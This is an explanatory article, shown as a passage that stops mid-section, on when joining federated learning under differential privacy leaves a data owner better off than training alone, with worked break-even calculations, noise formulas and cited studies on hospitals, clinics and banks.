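# When joint training makes a data owner better off than training alone: incentives for collaboration under privacy constraints

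## What does a data owner compare when deciding whether to join?

In joint training, several organisations or people use their data to train one machine-learning model, or several linked models, without sharing that data with each other. Each participant is a data owner, also called a client, silo, party or player in papers. Owners take part because a model trained on more data usually makes fewer errors. But the information they exchange can reveal something about their private records, and the standard protection, adding random noise, makes the model less accurate. An owner can always choose local training instead, which means training on its own data alone.

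A hospital with 10,000 patient records that wants to predict which patients will return within a month of discharge can train a model on those records and share nothing, or it can train jointly with other hospitals while each keeps its own records. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden explored joint training for heart-failure patients in a pilot run by the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY). IMY concluded that the models the hospitals exchanged might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project went no further, but that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to joint training when the risks are properly assessed.

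### A round of federated learning

The technique in that pilot was federated learning, the most common form of joint training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for data on phones. A coordinator, usually a server, sets up a model with arbitrary starting parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions). Training then goes in rounds:

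1. The coordinator sends the current parameters to the owners, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each owner runs a few passes of training over its own records. It works through them in small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the parameters would increase the error fastest, and shifts the parameters a little the opposite way.
3. Each owner sends back its changed parameters, or just the change, which is called the update.
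4. The coordinator averages what it receives, giving each owner a weight proportional to its number of records, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

If the hospital holds 10,000 of a federation's 50,000 records, its weight is 0.2. Training can take many rounds. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model at Google that took 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each.

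No record leaves the hospital, but an update is computed from records and contains information about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example. Many keyboard models have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and that parameter changes only if the user typed the word. Anyone who sees which parameters changed can tell which words the user typed.

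With other models an attacker has to work harder, for instance by searching for invented records that would have produced the same update. How well this works depends a good deal on who the attacker is. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *No More Guessing* that a malicious coordinator can recover rows of tabular data exactly, even from large batches, by tampering with the model it sends out. Valadi and colleagues assumed a coordinator that follows the rules and only inspects the updates it receives. They found that reconstructing images from modern image models appears improbable, even when the update comes from a single picture. They leave open whether this holds for other kinds of data, such as the tables that make up much of a hospital's data.

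The finished model can also leak private information. Models tend to fit their training records slightly better than other records, so someone who can query the model can sometimes tell whether a particular patient was in the training data, which is called a membership inference attack. If the data came from a heart-failure clinic, a successful attack also reveals the patient's diagnosis.

### Differential privacy

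Differential privacy puts a limit on all such leaks at once, whatever method the attacker uses. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as an entire training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit, for now one patient's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Any result of the training run would have been almost as likely if this patient's record had been different. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together. The term δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, usually set well below one divided by the number of records.

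Because ε appears in an exponent, budgets with similar values can give very different levels of privacy. The last column of this table applies to an observer who initially sees a 50% chance that the patient's record was in the data, when δ = 0.

| ε | Largest allowed probability ratio | Most the observer's 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | about 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

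At ε = 10 the formal guarantee permits near-certainty, but it is only an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, and a single (ε, δ) pair often gives a loose one. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a published image model. Based on (ε, δ) alone, an attacker who wrongly identifies 10% of non-members as members could correctly identify up to 99.95% of members. A full analysis of the same training run lowers that limit to 61%. The paper also shows that a procedure with ε = 8 can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 if their δ values differ. A data owner should therefore ask for δ along with ε, and preferably for the full analysis. The US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for judging such guarantees, partly because vendors may promise that re-identification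 is impossible, which no value of ε above zero can guarantee.

### How much noise a budget requires

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that the output can change when one protected unit changes. Suppose the hospital wants to release only its average length of stay, and stays run from 0 to 40 days. Replacing one patient out of 10,000 can move the average by at most 40/10,000 = 0.004 days. The Gaussian mechanism adds a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

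σ = (sensitivity / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

*Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains* (Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues, 2024) sets δ = 1/n², which makes the square root about 6.1 for this hospital. A budget of ε = 0.1 then requires noise of 0.24 days. If individual stays have a standard deviation of 10 days, chance alone makes the average of 10,000 stays uncertain by 0.1 days, so the noise is more than twice the sampling error. At ε = 0.5, it would be about half the sampling error. The theorem behind the formula covers only budgets below 1. Tsoy and colleagues apply it above 1 as an approximation, but for real training runs, software that computes the privacy loss numerically works better.

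A gradient has no natural maximum length, so private training sets one by clipping, which scales down any record's gradient that is longer than a fixed length. It then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that length. The usual algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Clipping lowers accuracy somewhat even without the noise, because it weakens the influence of unusual records.

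Training also uses the same records repeatedly, and the privacy losses add up, which is called composition. The simplest rule sums the budgets, so 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01 each use up ε = 10. Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula in which, for a fixed total budget, the noise variance in each round grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds therefore needs ten times the standard deviation. More rounds bring the model closer to the best fit but also make each round noisier, and *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) derives error bounds for this trade-off.

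The noise needed for a given privacy guarantee depends on how often each owner's data are used. In Google's older system, a single phone could contribute up to 8 times in the first 5,000 rounds of training an English keyboard model. Daly and colleagues built a system that spreads participation evenly and reduced this maximum to 3, which lowered the noise setting required for the same guarantee from 9.54 to 5.16. In a live test, users typed as fast with their best model as with the production model, and its privacy budget was one third the size, measured on a scale other than ε.

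### What the guarantee protects, and who adds the noise

So far the protected unit has been one record, but under owner-level protection it is an owner's whole dataset. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size publish the average length of stay across all their patients. Replacing one patient changes that average by at most 0.0004 days, while replacing one hospital's entire dataset could change it by 4 days. Owner-level protection therefore needs 10,000 times as much noise for the same ε.

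Owner-level protection suits phones, where the owner is the person to protect and averaging over millions of owners reduces the effect of the noise. For hospitals, banks and schools, Liu and colleagues argue for record-level protection, because privacy law protects patients and customers, and a hospital's participation may be public anyway. But a patient with several records, or with records at two hospitals, gets less protection than the stated ε implies. Many papers also don't make it prominent whether ε applies to a record or an owner, although an ε of 1 for a record is hardly comparable to an ε of 1 for a hospital.

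Someone also has to add the noise. With aggregate noise, a coordinator adds it once to the combined result, and the owners must trust the coordinator with what they send. With owner-added noise, each owner protects its own message first and need trust nobody. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) sets out the contrast under the names that most papers use, centralised and local differential privacy. (The second has nothing to do with local training.)

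Joint training is less accurate when the owners trust nobody else with their data. At record-level ε = 0.1, each of the ten hospitals adds noise of 0.24 days to its own average. Averaging ten independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of √10, to 0.077 days. A trusted coordinator would add 0.024 days in total, because one patient affects the combined average a tenth as much as a single hospital's average. The ratio between the two noise levels grows with the square root of the number of owners.

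### Secure aggregation

Cryptography can close most of that gap. Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the owners' updates without learning any individual update. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of owners agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two hospitals hold 12 and 7 and their secret is 30, the coordinator receives 42 and −23, which don't reveal either hospital's number but still add up to 19. The full protocol does this arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value looks uniformly random. It still works if up to a third of the participants drop out.

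Secure aggregation reveals the exact sum of the updates, with no noise added. In a federation of two, like the Swedish pilot, either hospital could subtract its own update from the sum to obtain the other's. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) discusses situations where secure aggregation alone clearly fails to give differential privacy. Larger groups offer some anonymity. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) reports on a group of drug companies in which a malicious member could learn that some company had trained on a given sample, but not which one, as long as every company took part in every round. If a company joined or left, the change in the results could reveal whether that company had used the sample. The companies considered the accuracy loss from differential privacy unacceptable and settled for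 secure aggregation plus legal controls.

Noise and secure aggregation work well together. Each owner adds a small share of the noise, too little to protect its message by itself, and secure aggregation hides the message until the shares have added up. The result has about as much noise as a trusted coordinator would have added, and *DisAgg* (2026) describes the combined guarantee as strong and provable. In numerical experiments on four open datasets, *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) found it significantly improved the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Daly and colleagues instead have phones upload encrypted training data to server processors that can decrypt it only for programs listed in a public log, and those programs add the noise. The owner then relies on the hardware, whose current generation has known security limitations.

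### Two quantities and three versions of the question

Tsoy and colleagues reduce the owner's decision to two quantities, the error of its final model and its privacy loss. Training alone leaves some error but causes no privacy loss, provided the owner does not share the model. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the error enough to make up for the privacy loss. How much is enough depends on the owner's preferences, which utility functions express.

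Comparing only these two quantities leaves out other factors listed in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025): the computing and communication that joint training requires, and benefits that arrive late or not at all. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that owners can stay below their local-training baseline for hundreds of rounds, so an owner that expects to quit early should not base its decision on the final model.

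A bigger source of confusion is that papers use the same description for different comparisons. In some, the owner must use the noisy shared model unchanged. In others, it may combine what it receives with its own clean data. In a third group, the owner's local model must also be private, for example because the hospital will publish it or let outsiders query it. The average-stay example gives quite different answers in the three cases. The table shows the typical error in days when each owner adds noise at ε = 0.1 and the hospitals are alike in size and patients.

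| What the owner may do | Alone | Two hospitals | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must use the noisy shared average | 0.100 | 0.187 | 0.083 |
| May combine it with its own clean data | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Its own figure must be private too | 0.264 | 0.187 | 0.083 |

In the first row, two hospitals that join forces end up with almost twice the error each had alone, because the shared figure includes the noise added to their own data. Only a large enough group offsets this noise, and the break-even number is the size at which that happens. In the second row, joining never increases the error, because the hospital still has its own exact average and can give a message from elsewhere a small weight if its noise is large. The remaining objection is that the message it sends in return leaks information. The hospital must also keep the combined figure in-house, because it is based on unprotected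 records. In the third row, the hospital gives up the same amount of privacy whether or not it joins, and averaging with others cancels part of the noise, so among similar hospitals joining is better even in a group of two.

Tsoy and colleagues use two of these set-ups. In their analysis of averages, the owner can combine messages with clean data, while in their analysis of model training it uses the shared model. Liu and colleagues study the case where the local model must be private. Combining is less straightforward with trained models than with averages. The owner usually trains the shared model further on its own records, which generally helps but is not guaranteed to beat local training.

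### Whose test data?

Published results often give a model's accuracy on test data pooled from all participants. That figure is useful to the coordinator, but a hospital deciding whether to join needs to compare the shared model's accuracy on its own patients with that of the model it could train alone. If the hospital supplies a tenth of the pooled test set, accuracy on its patients can fall by five percentage points while accuracy on everyone else's rises by two, and the pooled accuracy still rises by 1.3 points.

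*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) compares a shared next-word model, trained on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with models trained on each user's posts alone. The shared model was less accurate than the user's own for 9.22% of users. With owner-level differential privacy, that share rose to 21.16%, or 16,931 people. Further training on each user's own posts raised the differentially private model's accuracy by 2.12 points on average, more than the 1.42 points lost to the privacy protection.

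The same split appears among institutions. *PLayer-FL* (2025) compared local training with federated averaging on seven datasets. On skin-lesion images, the median owner did better alone, with 68.9% accuracy against 66.4%. On handwritten characters, the median owner did better in the federation, with 86.5% against 84.2%, and on intensive-care records the median was 74.7% either way. Because a median doesn't show how the other owners fared, *PLayer-FL* also reports the share of owners that a method leaves better off than both local training and plain federated averaging.

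## How many participants does it take to outweigh the noise?

The effect of noise is easiest to calculate when the owners want only an average. Suppose N owners hold n records each, the true average is the same for every owner, and individual records vary around it with variance s². Error here means mean squared error, which is the squared distance between an estimate and the true average, averaged over the random draws of records and noise. An owner that uses only its own records has an error of s²/n.

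Tsoy and colleagues use n = 100 and s = 10 in their simulations, with all values inside a range of 20, which makes the local error 1. This is the largest s possible for that range, and it occurs only when half the values are at each end. The same proportions apply to a clinic that has 100 patients and estimates what share of patients return within a month of discharge, when the true share is one half. One unit of typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) then corresponds to five percentage points.

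### When each owner adds its own noise

Each owner sends its average plus random noise with variance a². Variances of independent quantities add up, so one message has variance s²/n + a², and the plain mean of N messages has an error of

(s²/n + a²) / N.

Joining is better when this is smaller than s²/n. Multiplying both sides by N·n/s² gives the condition

N > 1 + a²n/s².

The last term, written r, is the variance of the noise divided by the local error. If the noise has four times the variance of the local average, the group needs more than five members.

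The privacy budget ε determines a². Replacing one record can move a clinic's average by at most 20/100 = 0.2. With δ = 1/n² = 0.0001, the usual formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of 0.2 · √(2 ln 12,500) / ε, or about 0.869/ε, so a² is about 0.755/ε². At ε = 0.5, a² is 3.02 and the break-even number is 5. At ε = 0.1, a² is 75.5 and the break-even number is 77. Reducing the budget by a factor of five therefore multiplies the noise variance by 25.

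For any range B, the ratio is

r = 2 ln(1.25n²) · (B/s)² / (nε²).

The break-even numbers of 5 and 77 are the most favourable this formula allows for 100 records, because B/s can't be less than 2. If only one patient in ten returns, B/s is 3.3 and the break-even number at ε = 0.1 rises to 211. For hospitals with 10,000 records each, where stays run from 0 to 40 days with a standard deviation of 10, the break-even number at ε = 0.1 is 7, so ten such hospitals gain from a shared average and two lose.

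The calculation also assumes that the outcome's range is known in advance, which is true of a yes/no outcome but not of a hospital bill. *Federated Transfer Learning with Differential Privacy* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) uses half the privacy budget to find a suitable range and the other half to release the average. Halving the budget for the release quadruples the noise variance, which would raise the break-even number in the clinic example from 77 to 303.

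On the other hand, the usual formula adds more noise than the guarantee requires. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derived the exact condition. With sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ, the release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. There is no closed formula for the smallest σ, but a computer finds it at once. For the clinics, a² falls from 75.5 to about 24 at ε = 0.1, and from 3.02 to 1.39 at ε = 0.5. The break-even numbers fall to 26 and 3. Thirty clinics that use the textbook formula at ε = 0.1 would therefore do worse together than alone, while the same thirty would gain with exact calibration and an identical guarantee.

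### When the group adds noise only once

A trusted coordinator adds noise once, to the combined average, and one record moves that average only 1/N as much. The noise variance is therefore a²/N² instead of a², and the error becomes

s²/(nN) + a²/N²,

and joining is better when N(N − 1) > r. The break-even number now grows roughly with the square root of r, not with r itself. At ε = 0.1 it drops from 77 to 10. The table lists break-even numbers for the most favourable range, B/s = 2, and keeps δ at 1/n² throughout.

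| Records per owner | ε | Owner-added, usual formula | Owner-added, exact | Aggregate, usual formula | Aggregate, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 77 | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Aggregate noise has the same advantage for a class of trained models as it does for averages. In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) found that the part of these models' error due to noise falls as 1/N when each owner protects its own messages and as 1/N² when a trusted intermediary shuffles them.

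Owners who trust no coordinator can get close to the same result by combining secure aggregation with small shares of noise. In *DP-Hype* (2025), each of N owners adds 1/N of the required noise variance. This is vulnerable to collusion because each owner knows the noise it added. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) analyses the worst case, in which the coordinator subtracts the noise of every owner that colludes with it. If half the owners collude, half the noise variance remains.

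In a small group, even one curious member can weaken privacy by subtracting its own share of the noise. If the owners enlarge their shares so that the full amount of noise remains after any one member does this, the condition for joining becomes (N − 1)² > r. For the clinics with 100 records, the break-even numbers under the usual formula stay at 3 and 10. Two owners gain nothing from splitting the noise, because each must add as much as it would alone.

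Secure aggregation also has practical drawbacks. Vithana, Cadambe and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Privacy Mechanisms for Differentially Private Distributed Mean Estimation*, point out that the standard protocol takes several rounds of messages and that its privacy abruptly fails once a third of the owners collude. In their alternative, pairs of owners agree beforehand on noise that largely cancels when the coordinator adds up the messages, and each owner sends a single message. The result is as accurate as with a trusted coordinator if everyone responds, and the error rises gradually as owners drop out, because part of their partners' noise no longer cancels.

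Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026), in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*, proved that a scheme of this kind can come arbitrarily close to a trusted coordinator's accuracy even when δ = 0. Independent noise then gives N times the trusted coordinator's squared error. Their privacy guarantee also holds against a coordinator that knows every other owner's data and noise, so collusion does not weaken it the way it weakens simple shares. They leave open how owners could generate the correlated noise securely and efficiently, so a group that wants the lower break-even numbers with δ = 0 still lacks a practical way to get them.

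### Why larger datasets suffer less and gain less

At ε = 0.1, clinics with 10,000 records each need a group of only 3, compared with 77 for clinics with 100 records. Having a hundred times as many records reduces the local error by a factor of 100 and the noise variance by a factor of about 5,000, so the ratio r falls from 75.5 to 1.49. The noise variance falls faster because one record's influence on the average shrinks in proportion to n, and the variance depends on the square of that influence. The noise variance would fall by a factor of 10,000 if δ did not shrink as well.

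A noisy message based on n records is as informative as n/(1 + r) clean records. At ε = 0.1, a message based on 100 records is equivalent to 1.3 clean records, while one based on 10,000 is equivalent to about 4,000.

Li and colleagues give a simpler rule, in which an owner contributes an effective sample of min(n, n²ε²) records. They also conclude that privacy adds almost no error once ε exceeds roughly 1/√n with owner-added noise, or 1/√(nN) with aggregate noise. These results describe how the error scales but omit constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal for small datasets. With 100 records and ε = 0.1, the rule gives an effective sample of 100, as if the noise did no harm, while the full calculation gives 1.3. The rule is therefore useful for understanding the trend, but a clinic needs the full calculation to decide whether to join.

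For a fixed total number of records, a few large owners reach a lower error than many small ones. With owner-added noise at ε = 0.1, 100 clinics with 100 records each reach an error of 0.76, while ten clinics with 1,000 records each reach 0.12. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* proves a lower bound with the same pattern for a broad class of estimation problems. When the total is fixed, its noise term rises in proportion to the number of owners. Clinics that already trust one another, such as those in the same health system, could therefore combine their averages first and join as one participant.

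Large owners have less to gain, however, because their own estimates are already good. In the readmission example, the typical error is 5 percentage points for a clinic with 100 patients and 0.5 points for one with 10,000. If three of the larger clinics pool noisy averages at ε = 0.1, their typical error falls to 0.46 points. Even a perfect estimate would improve on a larger clinic's local training by only half a point.

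### When the owner keeps using its own clean data

If an owner can combine the messages with its own clean average, there is no break-even number of participants, and its gain depends on the weight it gives each message.

To find the best weights, let v₁, v₂, … be the variances of the available estimates and w₁, w₂, … their weights, which must add up to 1 to keep the result unbiased. The combined variance is w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + …. It is smallest when shifting a little weight from one estimate to another makes no difference, that is, when w₁v₁ = w₂v₂ = …. Each weight is then proportional to 1/v, the precision of the estimate, and the combined precision is the sum of the individual precisions.

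The owner's clean average has precision ρ = n/s². A message from another owner has precision 1/(s²/n + a²). If γ is the sum of the others' precisions, the error is

1/(ρ + γ),

as Tsoy and colleagues show. In the example with 77 clinics and ε = 0.1, ρ is 1 and each message has a precision of 0.0131. The 76 messages together contribute 0.994, which brings the error down to 0.50. So the owner halves its error at the group size where the plain mean only just breaks even. Its own clean average gets about half of the total weight, and each message gets 0.0066.

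If all the messages carry the same amount of noise, the owner can subtract its own message from the published sum and treat the rest as a single estimate, without seeing the individual messages. This also works with aggregate noise. This table shows the error for clinics with 100 records at ε = 0.1 under the usual noise formula, with a local error of 1.

| Owners | Owner-added noise, plain mean | Owner-added noise, best weights | Aggregate noise, plain mean | Aggregate noise, best weights |
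|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.2 | 0.987 | 19.4 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 7.65 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.510 |
| 77 | 0.993 | 0.502 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Good weighting matters most in small groups, where it turns a 38-fold increase in error into a slight decrease. In large groups, the plain mean is almost as good, and whether the owners can arrange aggregate noise matters much more than the weighting. With ten clinics, the best weights and owner-added noise together reduce the error by about a tenth, while the same weights with aggregate noise reduce it by half.

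Weighting also works between owners of different sizes. If a clinic with 100 patients and a hospital with 10,000 exchange one message each, both at ε = 0.1, the clinic's typical error in the readmission example falls from 5 percentage points to 0.8. The hospital gains the equivalent of 1.3 extra records. Yu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when participants adapted a shared model to their own data, which is roughly how weighting carries over to trained models. Participants whose own models had been inaccurate gained the most.

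Because γ is never negative, the joint error 1/(ρ + γ) is never larger than the local error 1/ρ. An unlucky draw of noise can still make a particular estimate worse, but on average joining never reduces accuracy, whatever the privacy budget or group size. Apart from practical concerns, privacy loss is therefore the only reason not to join. For two clinics at ε = 0.1, joining reduces the error by 1.3% but leaks some information that training alone would not.

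In the formula, an owner's error depends on the noise that the others add but not on its own. This is awkward for the group, because sending a more accurate message helps everyone else while the sender only loses privacy.

### What the calculation assumes

All of this assumes the owners are estimating the same true average. If their averages differ, the others' messages pull each owner's estimate towards a wrong value, and the guarantee that accuracy never falls no longer applies.

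To set the weights, each owner also needs to know how noisy the messages are. Owners can publish the variance of the added noise, because differential privacy holds even when everyone knows the noise distribution. The variance of the underlying records is harder to know, because owners usually have to estimate it. *Differentially-Private Collaborative Online Personalized Mean Estimation* (2024) studies owners whose data arrive over time. Estimating the variances made the error larger at first, but the error eventually fell to the level reached with known variances. Owners with few records, who have the most to gain from collaboration, are therefore the most likely to choose poor weights.

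The owners must also send honest messages. If two owners have the same number of records, one that claims to have added no noise gets as much weight as the recipient's own average. In a group of two, a made-up message that is 20 points off would shift the recipient's estimate by 10 percentage points.

Finally, each person must appear in only one owner's data, as Liu and colleagues explicitly assume. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that the privacy budgets add up when a person has one record with each of several owners that add noise independently. A patient who visited two clinics that both use ε = 0.1 therefore has a weaker guarantee of ε = 0.2. To give such patients 0.1 overall, each clinic would have to use 0.05, which would raise the break-even number for the plain mean from 77 to 303. Neighbouring clinics are likely to share patients, so recruiting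 more of them to offset the noise can also increase the noise each one must add.

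## How do privacy budgets and dataset sizes change the result for trained models?

An owner that releases an average adds noise once. To train a model, it has to send a noisy message in every round, and all of these messages share one privacy budget. *The Value of Collaboration in Convex Machine Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wu, Farokhi and colleagues, 2019) shows how the resulting error depends on each owner's budget and number of records. The analysis covers convex models, for which any local minimum of the training error is also the global minimum. Examples are linear regression and the support vector machine, which separates two groups of records with a straight boundary.

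### How the noise adds up

From here on, n_i is owner i's number of records, n is the total over all owners, and ε_i is the owner's record-level budget for the whole training run. The algorithm runs for T rounds, a number the owners agree on beforehand:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to every owner.
2. Each owner averages the gradients of its records, adds noise and returns the result.
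3. The coordinator combines the answers, giving owner i a weight of n_i/n, and adjusts the model.

Each answer may use up ε_i/T of the budget. If no record's gradient is larger than Ξ, replacing one record changes the owner's average gradient by at most 2Ξ/n_i. The owners draw their noise from a Laplace distribution, which gives differential privacy with δ = 0. The variance this requires is

8Ξ²T²/(n_i²ε_i²).

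A small owner therefore adds much more noise than a large one. But its weight is also smaller, and the weight enters the variance squared, so owner i's contribution to the noise in the combined gradient is

(n_i/n)² · 8Ξ²T²/(n_i²ε_i²) = 8Ξ²T²/(n²ε_i²).

For a given privacy budget, the amount of noise an owner adds to the shared model does not depend on the size of its own dataset. A clinic with 1,000 records and a hospital with 100,000 add equal amounts of noise if they use the same budget.

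The main bound applies when the training error is smooth and curves upwards by at least some amount L in every direction. The expected training error then exceeds that of the best joint model without privacy by at most

(8Ξ²ρ/L) · (1/n²) · Σ 1/ε_i²,

plus a remainder that is supposed to vanish with enough rounds. The factor 1/n² comes from the weights and the sensitivity together. The budgets appear as a sum because the owners' noise is independent, and they are squared because variance is. The constant ρ scales the training steps, and L is in the denominator because a given error in the gradient matters less where the curve is steep.

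Doubling every dataset or every privacy budget cuts this bound to a quarter, while doubling the number of owners with equal-sized datasets halves it, as with averages. One owner with a small privacy budget can dominate the sum, since an owner with ε = 0.1 contributes as much as a hundred owners with ε = 1.

### Loans and card fraud

Wu and colleagues tested the bound by dividing about 890,000 loans from the peer-to-peer lending platform Lending Club among three imaginary banks. The banks trained a linear model that predicts a loan's interest rate from ten features. With 250,000 loans per bank and 100 rounds, raising every bank's privacy budget ε from 1 to 10 reduced the excess training error about 100-fold, which matches the predicted 1/ε² scaling. The excess error was also inversely proportional to the square of the dataset size.

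The same pattern appeared when three banks trained a support vector machine to detect fraud in European card transactions from 2013. With 30,000 transactions per bank and ε = 1, the private model's fit was on average "within 90%" of the non-private model's. Fit here refers to training error, which is not very informative because a bank would need to know how many frauds the model catches. Only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent, or about 52 per bank, so a model that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time.

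In a further experiment, two of the banks kept a fixed size and budget while the first bank's varied. Loans and card fraud gave similar results:

| The two partners | Excess error of the shared model |
|---|---|
| Small and cautious | Very large, whatever budget the first bank chooses |
| Small and eager to share | Depends strongly on the first bank's size and budget |
| Large and cautious | Follows the first case, but at a lower level |
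| Large and eager to share | Low, almost regardless of the first bank |

In the first case, a bank with 100,000 records and ε = 1 is joined by two partners that each have 1,000 records and use ε = 0.1. Adding them increases the total number of records by only 2% but raises the sum of 1/ε² from 1 to 201, which makes the bound 193 times as large. Wu and colleagues conclude that groups should exclude owners with small datasets and strict privacy budgets, but that owners with strict budgets are sometimes worth including if their datasets are large.

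### When does a newcomer help?

The bound gives an exact version of this advice. Suppose a group has n records and its members' values of 1/ε² add up to S. A newcomer with m records and budget ε lowers the bound if (S + 1/ε²)/(n + m)² is less than S/n², which means

ε > 1 / √( S · [(1 + m/n)² − 1] ).

If two owners have 100,000 records each and use ε = 1, then n = 200,000 and S = 2. A newcomer with 1,000 records improves the bound only if its ε exceeds about 7, while a newcomer with 100,000 records needs an ε above only about 0.63. If the two owners used ε = 0.1 instead, both thresholds would be a tenth as high. Whether a newcomer of a given size improves the bound therefore depends on the ratio of its ε to the group's.

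A higher upper bound on the error doesn't necessarily mean a higher error. But the small newcomer does make every training step noisier, because the variance of the noise in the combined gradient is an exact value, not a bound, and it rises in the same proportion.

The harm comes from weighting by size. The newcomer has 0.5% of the records and gets 0.5% of the weight, although its answers are a hundred times as noisy (in standard deviation) as those of a large owner with the same ε. Since the noise variance of an answer is proportional to 1/(n_iε_i)², the weights that minimise the total noise are proportional to (n_iε_i)². The combined noise variance is then proportional to

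1 / Σ (n_iε_i)².

Adding an owner can only increase the sum in the denominator, so it cannot make the gradient noisier. The table shows the effect of adding an owner with ε = 1 to the two large ones.

| Newcomer's records | Smallest ε that helps when weighting by size | Change in noise variance at ε = 1, weighting by size | Change at ε = 1, weighting by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.1 | +49% | −0.005% |
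| 10,000 | 2.2 | +36% | −0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | −33% | −33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | −96% | −98% |

The small newcomer now does no harm but barely helps. If chance variation among the records also matters, the best weight is one over the total variance, as it was for averages.

Noise-based weights pull the shared model towards the data of large owners with loose budgets. This does little harm if everyone's data follow the same pattern. If they don't, the group has to balance lower noise against a model that represents some members poorly. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem. Each owner reports its budget and dataset size, and the coordinator calculates how often to select each owner for a training round. The objective penalises both the noise and any departure from selection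 by dataset size.

The best solution provably never excludes any owner completely. The noise penalty grows with the square of an owner's selection probability, so a very small probability adds almost no penalty, while leaving the owner out shifts the model away from that owner's data. The advice to exclude owners with small datasets and strict privacy requirements therefore holds only if the group weights owners by dataset size.

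In their experiments with privacy budgets drawn at random between 0 and 1 and similar data for all owners, the method reached 68.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 28.0% when selecting by dataset size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 32% in a setting with dissimilar data, while the alternatives stayed below 23%. These gains are large, but the accuracies are still poor. An ordinary network trained without privacy protection gets more than 99% of the digits right, and an owner with a reasonable amount of data could easily beat 68.7% alone.

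Wu and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the noise, in which one owner acts as coordinator and adds no noise to its own gradients, because nobody else sees the finished model. But the other owners need the current model to compute their gradients during training, and that model would contain information from the coordinating owner's unprotected records. An owner can safely use its data without noise once the owners stop exchanging messages, for instance by training the finished model further and not sharing the result.

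### Does joining beat local training?

So far the comparison has been with a joint model trained without privacy, which shows how much the noise worsens the joint model but not whether an owner does better by joining than by training alone. *The Cost of Privacy in Asynchronous Differentially-Private Machine Learning* (Farokhi, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares the private joint model with local training. In its algorithm, the coordinator contacts one randomly chosen owner at a time, so the owners don't all have to be online at once. Training lasts 1,000 such exchanges.

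For the loan data, each bank had 10,000 records. The first bank gained from joining if more than 5 banks had an ε of at least 10, or if more than 100 had an ε of at least 2.5. Giving 100 banks separate records would take a million loans, more than the dataset contains, so the 100-bank result can't come from separate records for every bank.

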